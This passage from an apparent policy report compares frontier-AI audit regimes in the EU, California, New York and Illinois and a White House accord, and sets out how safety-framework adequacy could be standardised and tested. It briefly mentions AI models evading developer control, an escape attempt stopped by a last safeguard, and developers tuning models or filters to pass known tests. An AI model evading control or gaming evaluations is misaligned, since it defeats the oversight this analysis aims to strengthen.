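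False assurance can also do harm outside court. A board that has a certificate may stop asking questions, and a regulator may send its few inspectors elsewhere. Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry's and QinetiQ's representatives "were lulled into a false sense of security" by BAE's presentation of unfinished work. Supporters of private audits can reply that the alternative is often no outside check. METR's reviews of Anthropic did improve the company's reports, but those reviews stated their limits and gave Anthropic no legal protection. A certificate should carry legal weight only if someone other than the developer chose the certifier.

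The consequences of failing a review also matter. Fathom compares three American proposals. A federal bill would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment, Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter one, and OpenAI's would give the government an advisory role. If the government could only advise, a developer could respond to a bad review as X responded to FTI's.

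## What do laws and agreements require to be checked?

When FTI criticised X, the company could change auditors, but European law still required it to have one. By contrast, no American law in force in December 2026 requires frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require this, from January 2028. Until then, the nearest equivalent is a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

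| Instrument | Who checks what | Compliance or adequacy | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer assesses its risks and its framework; outside evaluators test most new models; the AI Office can investigate | Both | The AI Office; the public gets summaries in some cases | Orders, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
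| California's SB 53 | The developer assesses its own models | Compliance | The public, with redactions; the state gets incident reports | Up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer assesses its own models | Compliance | The public, with redactions; the state gets incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer checks its framework, reports and public statements | Mainly compliance | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
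| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator hired by the developer checks its controls | Compliance | A committee of the board | The company should fix the problem; there is no penalty |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Code of Practice sets out the requirements in more detail. Developers can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, but those that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, have to show compliance in some other way.

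The Code comes closer than the American instruments to requiring a full risk mapping. After identifying its risks, a signatory must write scenarios for how each could lead to harm, model them with at least state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must then compare the results with its own acceptance criteria, which must include measurable risk tiers and a safety margin for what it doesn't know. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The Code leaves each signatory to decide how much risk is acceptable.

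The Code requires each signatory to assess, at least once a year, whether it kept to its framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks its models pose. The developer does this review itself. The Code also calls for someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board or a similar independent body that the company's risk processes are adequate. It requires outside assurance only "as appropriate".

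Qualified independent evaluators must also test a new model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exemption is generous while so few organisations can do the work, although a developer that uses it must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code doesn't require the evaluators to look for harms that the developer's mapping leaves out.

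The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives each signatory's framework and a report on each model, normally without redactions. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026, though developers have another year to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model.

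The Code is voluntary, so the Commission can fine a developer only for breaching the Act. But the Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission could object to a weak framework even if the developer had followed it fully. None of the American instruments gives a public body that power. The Commission has had it for only four months, so how strictly it will judge adequacy is still uncertain.

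### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both rely on disclosure. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm Latham & Watkins, the laws' main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger.

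Neither state requires an independent audit. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and their mitigations, but Latham & Watkins calls this "a self-described policy commitment". A developer could presumably comply by disclosing that it makes little use of third parties.

A developer can be liable under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, but not for having written a weak one, which gives it a reason to promise less. A company that promises to test every model for biological risk each month violates the law if it misses a month, while a rival that promises only a yearly test and runs it does not. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have addressed this by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act dropped the ban and adopted California's approach.

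The laws also cover fewer harms than a good mapping would. California, New York and Illinois all define a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

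The phishing losses that Anterola and colleagues estimated fall outside this definition because they consist of many small thefts. Much of the first row of the opening table also falls outside it, because a person directs that attack and the definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful oversight. A developer could leave that row out of its framework and still comply with all three laws, but not with the EU Code, which requires signatories to always consider cyberattacks.

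### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page commitment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitment's four layers. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. A committee of independent directors receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

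Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses only whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what is intended. If it designs a filter to block 80% of attempts at misuse and the filter does so, the filter is operating as intended, even if the company would need to block 96% to stay within a sensible tolerance. The accord also calls for "robust" controls, which gives a strict auditor some reason to criticise a weak filter, but the assigned task is still a compliance audit.

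In early December the companies agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

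An auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check, which the company itself will write. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI may not even need to do that, because they already host outside evaluators and the accord accepts an evaluator in place of an auditor.

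A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the accord's main value is that it commits six companies to outside review, including some that have had much less of it than Anthropic.

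The federal government's checks are voluntary too. A June 2026 executive order set up a process in which developers can work with the government to examine the cybersecurity implications of new models before release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish the framework it would use. Only companies that might take part would know the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the government is checking compliance or adequacy, or what would make a model fail.

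Congress could make outside review compulsory through the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), but the act is still a bill. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Duball described Congress as at an impasse. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The audit in Illinois

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws. Its main addition to them is an annual audit. Late amendments clarified what the audit should include and who could perform it, and moved the date from 2027 to 2028. Rewind 93.5, a radio station, reported that the amendments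 responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, among others.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to retain a third party every year to audit its compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section covers the safety framework, the reports on new models, the quarterly summaries sent to the state on risk from internal use, a ban on misleading statements, and the rules on redaction. The auditor does not have to check the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections, although law firms often describe the audit as covering the whole Act.

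The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including by employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects this to severely limit the choice of auditors at first, because accountants may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits.

Under the conflict-of-interest rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. A member of the audit team can have a conflict as long as the report discloses it. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules, and the Act doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

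The Act lets the auditor see all "materials" that are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to running systems. An auditor could argue that it can't assess a company's internal controls without seeing them in operation, and a developer could reply that "materials" does not include systems. If the developer won, the auditor would have difficulty noticing a failure like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where a classifier was not running.

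In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements to how the developer ensures compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The rest of the report covers who took part in the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, what methods they used and what information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Recording what the auditor reviewed helps protect against the kind of neglect seen in the Nimrod case.

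Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. If the officials ask to see the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. But another section exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one.

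An unfavorable audit finding carries no penalty in itself. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, has to sue over the underlying breach, such as a misleading statement or a failure to follow the framework. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit is also a violation, but the maximum penalty for a first violation is the same as Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate of what an AAL-2 audit costs. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Lawsuits under other laws may matter more than the fine, because a published finding of non-compliance could help the people who bring them. Cooley, another law firm, warns its clients that audit findings may become evidence in litigation.

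A developer can't use the White House accord to avoid the Illinois audit. The Act lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document if the state designates one. But the federal rules must cover incident reporting and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The accord is a promise by companies, and its four layers do not include reporting incidents to the government.

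Legislators elsewhere have concentrated on who may act as an auditor. California considered two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with the state and the public could report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would have let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study. None of these proposals would require a developer to undergo an audit, but a register of auditors would help Illinois, whose Act sets out what an auditor must know but leaves the developer to decide who qualifies.

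### Could a weak framework pass?

Suppose a developer's framework requires biological-weapons filters only when a model triples people's scores in a trial of planning weapons work. (Anthropic once set its threshold in such trials at 2.) The developer runs the promised trial on a new model and finds that it raises scores to 2.5 times the level without it. The developer records that the threshold has not been reached, publishes its report and releases the model without filters. An auditor then checks the developer's compliance with Section 10.

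The developer has a good argument under the Act's text that it should pass. Its framework must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", but the Act sets no minimum for those thresholds and no limit on the residual risk. This developer has defined a threshold, published it and acted on it. The auditor's recommendations are supposed to concern compliance, and the Act does not list a weak framework as a violation.

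The duty to review the "adequacy of mitigations" before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company gives an auditor one possible ground for failing the developer. The framework must describe how the developer does this review, and the developer must then carry it out. If the review consisted of one signature on a form, the auditor could report that the developer had not really implemented its framework. But the developer judges whether the mitigations are adequate, so a serious review that reached a bad conclusion would still meet the Act's requirement.

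The assessment of internal controls looks more promising. Cooley interprets the new audits as "verifying the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures", which would allow an auditor to test whether a filter works where the framework requires one. In this example the framework doesn't require a filter, so there is no control to test, and the assessment would have to extend to whether the threshold itself is sensible. But the Act's wording suggests a focus on who is responsible for carrying out the rules and how much authority they have.

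The provision on equivalent federal rules also suggests that legislators expected auditors to examine the risk assessment itself, not merely confirm that one exists. To qualify, federal rules must require outside audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that match the Illinois requirements. This evidence is weak because the provision describes the Illinois audit loosely. It also refers to audits of incident reporting, which Section 10 does not cover.

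The ban on misleading statements is a better argument than any of these. It is part of Section 10, so the auditor has to check whether the developer complied with it. If the developer had written that its safeguards kept biological risk "very low", the auditor would have to decide whether that was misleading. The Act excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. To judge whether it was reasonable, the auditor would have to examine the trial, the threshold and the missing filters, which is in effect an adequacy review of that one claim. A developer can avoid this review by claiming less, such as by writing only that it applies filters to models that triple people's scores, which would have been true in this case.

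The developer in the example would therefore probably pass, as long as it did not exaggerate. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a statement of good intentions without such protocols should fail. But a framework that has these protocols and sets lax thresholds still meets the definition.

An auditor who passed the developer could still write in the report that a threshold of 3 was too high, and the developer would have to publish that criticism unless it had grounds for redacting it. The Act neither forbids nor requires such a comment, and most auditors of online platforms in Europe checked only procedures even though their law required more. The first Illinois reports will show how auditors read the Act. They may take a while, because the Act, like the accord, sets a date for retaining the auditor but not for finishing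 the audit.

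## How could a standard of adequacy be set?

A standard of adequacy is a rule for deciding whether a risk mapping is good enough. The Act sets no such standard, so an Illinois auditor who suspects that a threshold of 3 is too lax has nothing to compare it with. A standard could prescribe the steps a developer must follow, cap the residual risk, require the developer to match the best current practice, or require the developer to convince a reviewer with a safety case.

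### Four verdicts on the same filters

The same safeguards can meet one of these standards and fail another. The following example uses the cyberattack row from the opening table, with invented facts. People make 1,000 attempts a year to use the model for break-ins, and half would succeed if nothing blocked them. In tests, the developer's filters block 97% of attempts, while the best competitor's filters block 99%. The head of misuse prevention owns the risk, follows a written procedure and repeats the tests every three months. The testers have never tried splitting a malicious request across several accounts.

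| Standard | Question | Verdict | What could reverse the verdict without any change to the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps | Did the developer identify, analyse, evaluate and treat the risk? | Pass | The head of misuse prevention leaves and nobody takes over |
| Numerical tolerance | Do at most 20 attempts a year succeed? | Pass, with 15 | Attempts double, so 30 succeed |
| Best current practice | Do the filters block as much as the best competitor's? | Fail | The competitor weakens its filters to 95% |
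| Safety case | Has the developer convinced an independent reviewer? | Fail for now | New tests show that the filters also stop split requests |

The best-known prescribed steps come from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk-management standard. An organisation sets its scope and criteria, then works through the steps in the table. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same approach to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is broader and covers how an organisation runs all its AI processes, including risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues explain in their comparison of safety frameworks with international standards. Auditors can easily check whether a developer followed the steps. They can also ask it to justify its criteria, but the developer still chooses them, so it could tolerate 200 break-ins a year instead of 20 and still pass if it documented its reasons well.

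A numerical tolerance is the only one of the four that limits the harm directly. But the verdict depends on how accurate the estimates are, and nobody knows how many criminals will try. If the true number of attempts were 10,000, 150 would succeed.

Comparison with competitors avoids that problem because it needs only their test results. It also shows that better filters are feasible. But it can fail a developer whose risk is tolerable, as it does here. It would also pass the least poor filters if every company's filters were poor.

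Only the reviewer of the safety case asks about split requests. A reviewer can raise a danger that isn't in the rules, but one who had never heard of split requests would have approved the filters.

The standards can also work together. A tolerance defines what the safety case has to prove, and the steps and comparisons supply some of the evidence. Without a tolerance, the reviewer has to decide alone how much risk is too much.

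### The fullest trial of a written standard

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. It derives the criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues and sorts them into four equally weighted groups.

Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly thorough treatment. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations, so a company can dispute any of them.

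Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
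| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by adopting practices other companies already use. But best practice is a limited standard, because a company that copied the best of everything would still score only 39% in risk analysis.

No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so all twelve scored 0% on that criterion. Nine of the twelve also scored 0% for committing to a process that could find new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework promised a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk as they emerged, but the version that Stelling and colleagues scored did not.

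No company reached 25% on setting a risk tolerance. xAI defined a catastrophe caused by misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither stated what probability of such an event it would find unacceptable. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse either, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to bypass them below 1%.

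Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to internal audit. It was unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check whether staff had followed procedures.

Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The developer that required biological-weapons filters only when a model tripled people's scores would earn credit for its precise threshold. It would probably outscore a company that promised to act on any "meaningful uplift", even if that company was much more cautious in practice. Companies may also break their commitments. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

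The scorers were not entirely independent either. All six worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, and three of them had helped to write the framework behind the criteria. The paper discloses that SaferAI had also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. These ties are a reason for caution about the ranking, but they matter less for the gaps the scorers found in the frameworks, because anyone can read a framework and see whether it mentions internal audit.

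### Later grades and changed frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. For safety frameworks, it gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Of the four companies that had published no framework, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly because they had safety teams, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

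The institute used SaferAI's criteria for this part of the index but left the grading to a panel of seven experts. Each expert graded the subjects they knew and decided how much weight to give each criterion, and the institute averaged the grades. A panel can mark down a weak threshold that would earn credit on a checklist, but a company can't tell from an average which change would have improved its grade.

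Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued new frameworks after the earlier scoring and before the institute collected its evidence, but OpenAI and xAI did not. SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

Anthropic made the most debated change in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company stopped implying it would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. The company also turned some future safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it introduced its risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to promises the company would not keep. One of the institute's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

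The change exposes a weakness of weighted averages. Under the 65 criteria, Anthropic would presumably lose marks for dropping the pause and might gain some for being more open, so its total could stay the same. A regulator who thinks a pause is essential should require one regardless of a developer's other scores.

The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

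### Where experts still disagree

Some of the gaps exist because nobody has settled what should fill them. In their 2026 survey of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues distinguish between problems without scientific consensus, conflicts between AI developers' practices and established risk management, and failures to do what everybody already agrees on.

Developers' shortcomings in internal audit look like a failure to act, since other industries have used it for decades. A standard could require it now. Measuring the risk from a frontier model is more of a scientific problem, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is why even the combined best practices score poorly on it. A standard that prescribed one method today might prescribe the wrong one, so it would be safer to let developers choose a method, provided they justify the choice and a reviewer can reject it.

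Research alone can't resolve a conflict over what should count as risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO 31000, a developer could treat sales lost to strict filters as a risk alongside the break-ins that the filters prevent. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI. That is the better choice for a standard meant to protect the public, because the victims of a break-in don't profit from the sales.

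A similar conflict exists over thresholds. Developers usually base them on what a model can do, whereas international standards base them on how likely and how severe the harm would be. A model that is very good at hacking poses little risk of misuse if only a few trusted people can use it, and a weaker one may pose more if anyone can download it. In their comparison, Ziosi and colleagues recommend tying every threshold to likelihood and severity, so that "high" means the same for cyberattacks as for biological weapons. They don't settle whether developers should weigh the remaining risk against a model's benefits.

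Adopting the international standards would not be enough, because some developers' frameworks contain useful elements that those standards lack. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents, and risk-management standards rarely provide for outside testing.

Experts also disagree about how rigid a standard should be. Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because expensive safeguards or a pause would follow. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility helps companies learn, but object that outsiders can't hold a company to a vague promise. Anthropic had a reason to stay silent because it applied the threshold itself. If an outside evaluator decided whether a model had crossed it, the company couldn't avoid the consequences that way.

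### Who should write it

Companies wrote the first safety frameworks, know their own systems best, and can revise a framework within weeks. But a company that writes its own standard can lower it when compliance becomes expensive. Williams and Freund point out that even under its new policy, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Standards bodies work by consensus, which gives many parties a chance to find mistakes but also lets any participating company argue for a weaker standard. They also have the least experience with this technology, since they developed most of the existing AI standards before general-purpose models appeared.

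A regulator can impose one standard on every company in its jurisdiction, and it answers, at least indirectly, to the people who bear the risk. But it may lack expertise, and it may keep its standard secret, as the White House did with its framework for evaluating frontier AI. Outsiders can't correct a standard they haven't seen, although some details of its tests have to stay secret so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

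Regulators can leave some of the drafting to others. METR (2025) produced a safety framework template, based mainly on the EU Code of Practice, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. METR updated the template about five weeks after the final Code appeared and put it in the public domain.

A regulator or legislature should decide how many break-ins a year are tolerable, because that is a question about what the public should have to accept. Aviation regulators already decide how much risk is tolerable for aircraft. Evaluators, standards bodies and developers should together settle the technical question of how to measure whether filters keep break-ins below that number. The developer then has to show that its own model passes.

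### Box-ticking, falling standards and slow revision

A developer can meet a written standard without becoming safer. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks. But when Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had a clear policy of stopping if their safeguards proved too weak, none got above 50%, and eight got 25% or less. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, which would have been enough to satisfy a checklist item for "conditions for halting".

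To prevent this, a standard can require results instead of documents. For the cyberattack row, the developer would have to show what share of outside testers' attempts got past the filters, including attempts that used methods the developer didn't know about in advance. Testers would also need to change their methods regularly, because a developer that knows the test can build filters that stop the tested attacks and little else.

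Standards that depend on competitors have a different weakness, because they can fall without anyone breaking a rule. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 let the company justify deploying a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond that from competitors' models. The version of Meta's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored applied its threshold only if a model would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario. Suppose each company is allowed to let through a 20% larger share of misuse attempts than its competitors did the year before. If all of them start at 2% and use the full allowance, the share after four years is 2% × 1.2⁴, or about 4.1%, so it has doubled even though every company complied every year.

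The remedy is to set a fixed minimum and use comparisons with other developers only to raise the requirement above it. Anthropic's current policy includes such a comparison: if a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them if the cost is similar.

The Frontier Model Forum has objected that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a good argument against relying on one company's promise, but a much weaker one against a legal minimum that binds every developer in a country. Such a minimum would still not bind developers in other countries.

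Slow revision is mainly a problem for standards bodies. The International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's partner on the AI standards, can leave as many as twelve years between reviews, compared with ISO's five. A filter test that old would omit every trick invented since. The tolerance needs revising much less often, because better models don't make people more willing to have their data stolen. A standard could therefore keep the tolerance in a main text that rarely changes and put the tests in an annex that experts revise every few months. Each test would need an expiry date, so that it lapses if nobody renews it.

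Frequent revision can also let a company weaken a policy while appearing to update it. METR found an update policy in all twelve frameworks, but these policies did not prevent such weakening. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many statements about its own actions and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress from one of its thresholds for AI research, leaving only "substantially accelerating" progress.

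Such changes can be reasonable, but neither company clearly justified its own. Stelling and colleagues recommend a log that explains each change. A regulator could also impose a waiting period before any change that weakens a requirement takes effect, so that a company can't relax a threshold in the week its new model crosses it.

Revising a standard also makes progress harder to track. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous index and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Most of the grades therefore rest on comparable evidence from one edition to the next, but the index keeps some criteria that the panel might no longer choose.

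### Testing the standard itself

If a standard is clear, two competent reviewers who apply it separately to the same evidence should usually reach the same verdict. A simple percentage exaggerates how often they do, because reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistical measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

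Suppose two reviewers each judge 50 rows of a mapping. They both pass 35, both fail 5 and disagree on 10, so they agree on 80%. Each passes 40 rows, or 80%, so by chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement that low would be a poor basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. The standard's writers could use the 10 disputed rows to find which wording to fix.

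Neither of the public ratings includes a figure for how far separate reviewers would differ. Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, which probably improved the scores but removed the evidence of that difference. The institute's experts graded separately, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It could publish the spread of those grades without naming anyone.

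The two ratings are roughly comparable. They rank the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the same order, except that Meta is narrowly above Google DeepMind in one and below it in the other. This agreement is only weak evidence of reliability, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, and three of the five frameworks changed between the two ratings.

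Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, like those who assumed the Nimrod was safe. So a standard has to be checked against later incidents as well. If it works, rows that pass should lead to fewer incidents than rows that fail.

Comparing whole companies would be misleading. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2025 and the best-documented failures of 2026. They have some of the most capable models and let outsiders investigate, so they may have had more that could go wrong and hidden less of what did.

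Comparing individual criteria is more informative. Anthropic had apparently not listed the gap on its contractor platforms as a danger, nor had OpenAI listed cooperation between its agents, and both companies had scored almost nothing for looking for unknown risks. This fits the standard well, but every other company also scored almost nothing, so the criterion could not have predicted which companies would have an incident.

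A proper test would need far more data. If 5% of the rows that pass led to an incident each year, compared with 10% of the rows that fail, researchers would need about 430 rows of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Twelve developers with 30 rows each would need more than two years to provide that much data, even if half the rows failed, and the models and the standard would both have changed by then. Counting near misses, such as an escape attempt that only the last safeguard stopped, would produce results sooner.

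All of this depends on honest incident reporting, because otherwise the standard will seem to work best for the companies that report least. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the US Super Intelligence Force had assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting. For a fair comparison, reviewers would also have to record their verdict on each row before any incident, because afterwards it is too easy to find a criterion that seems to have predicted it.
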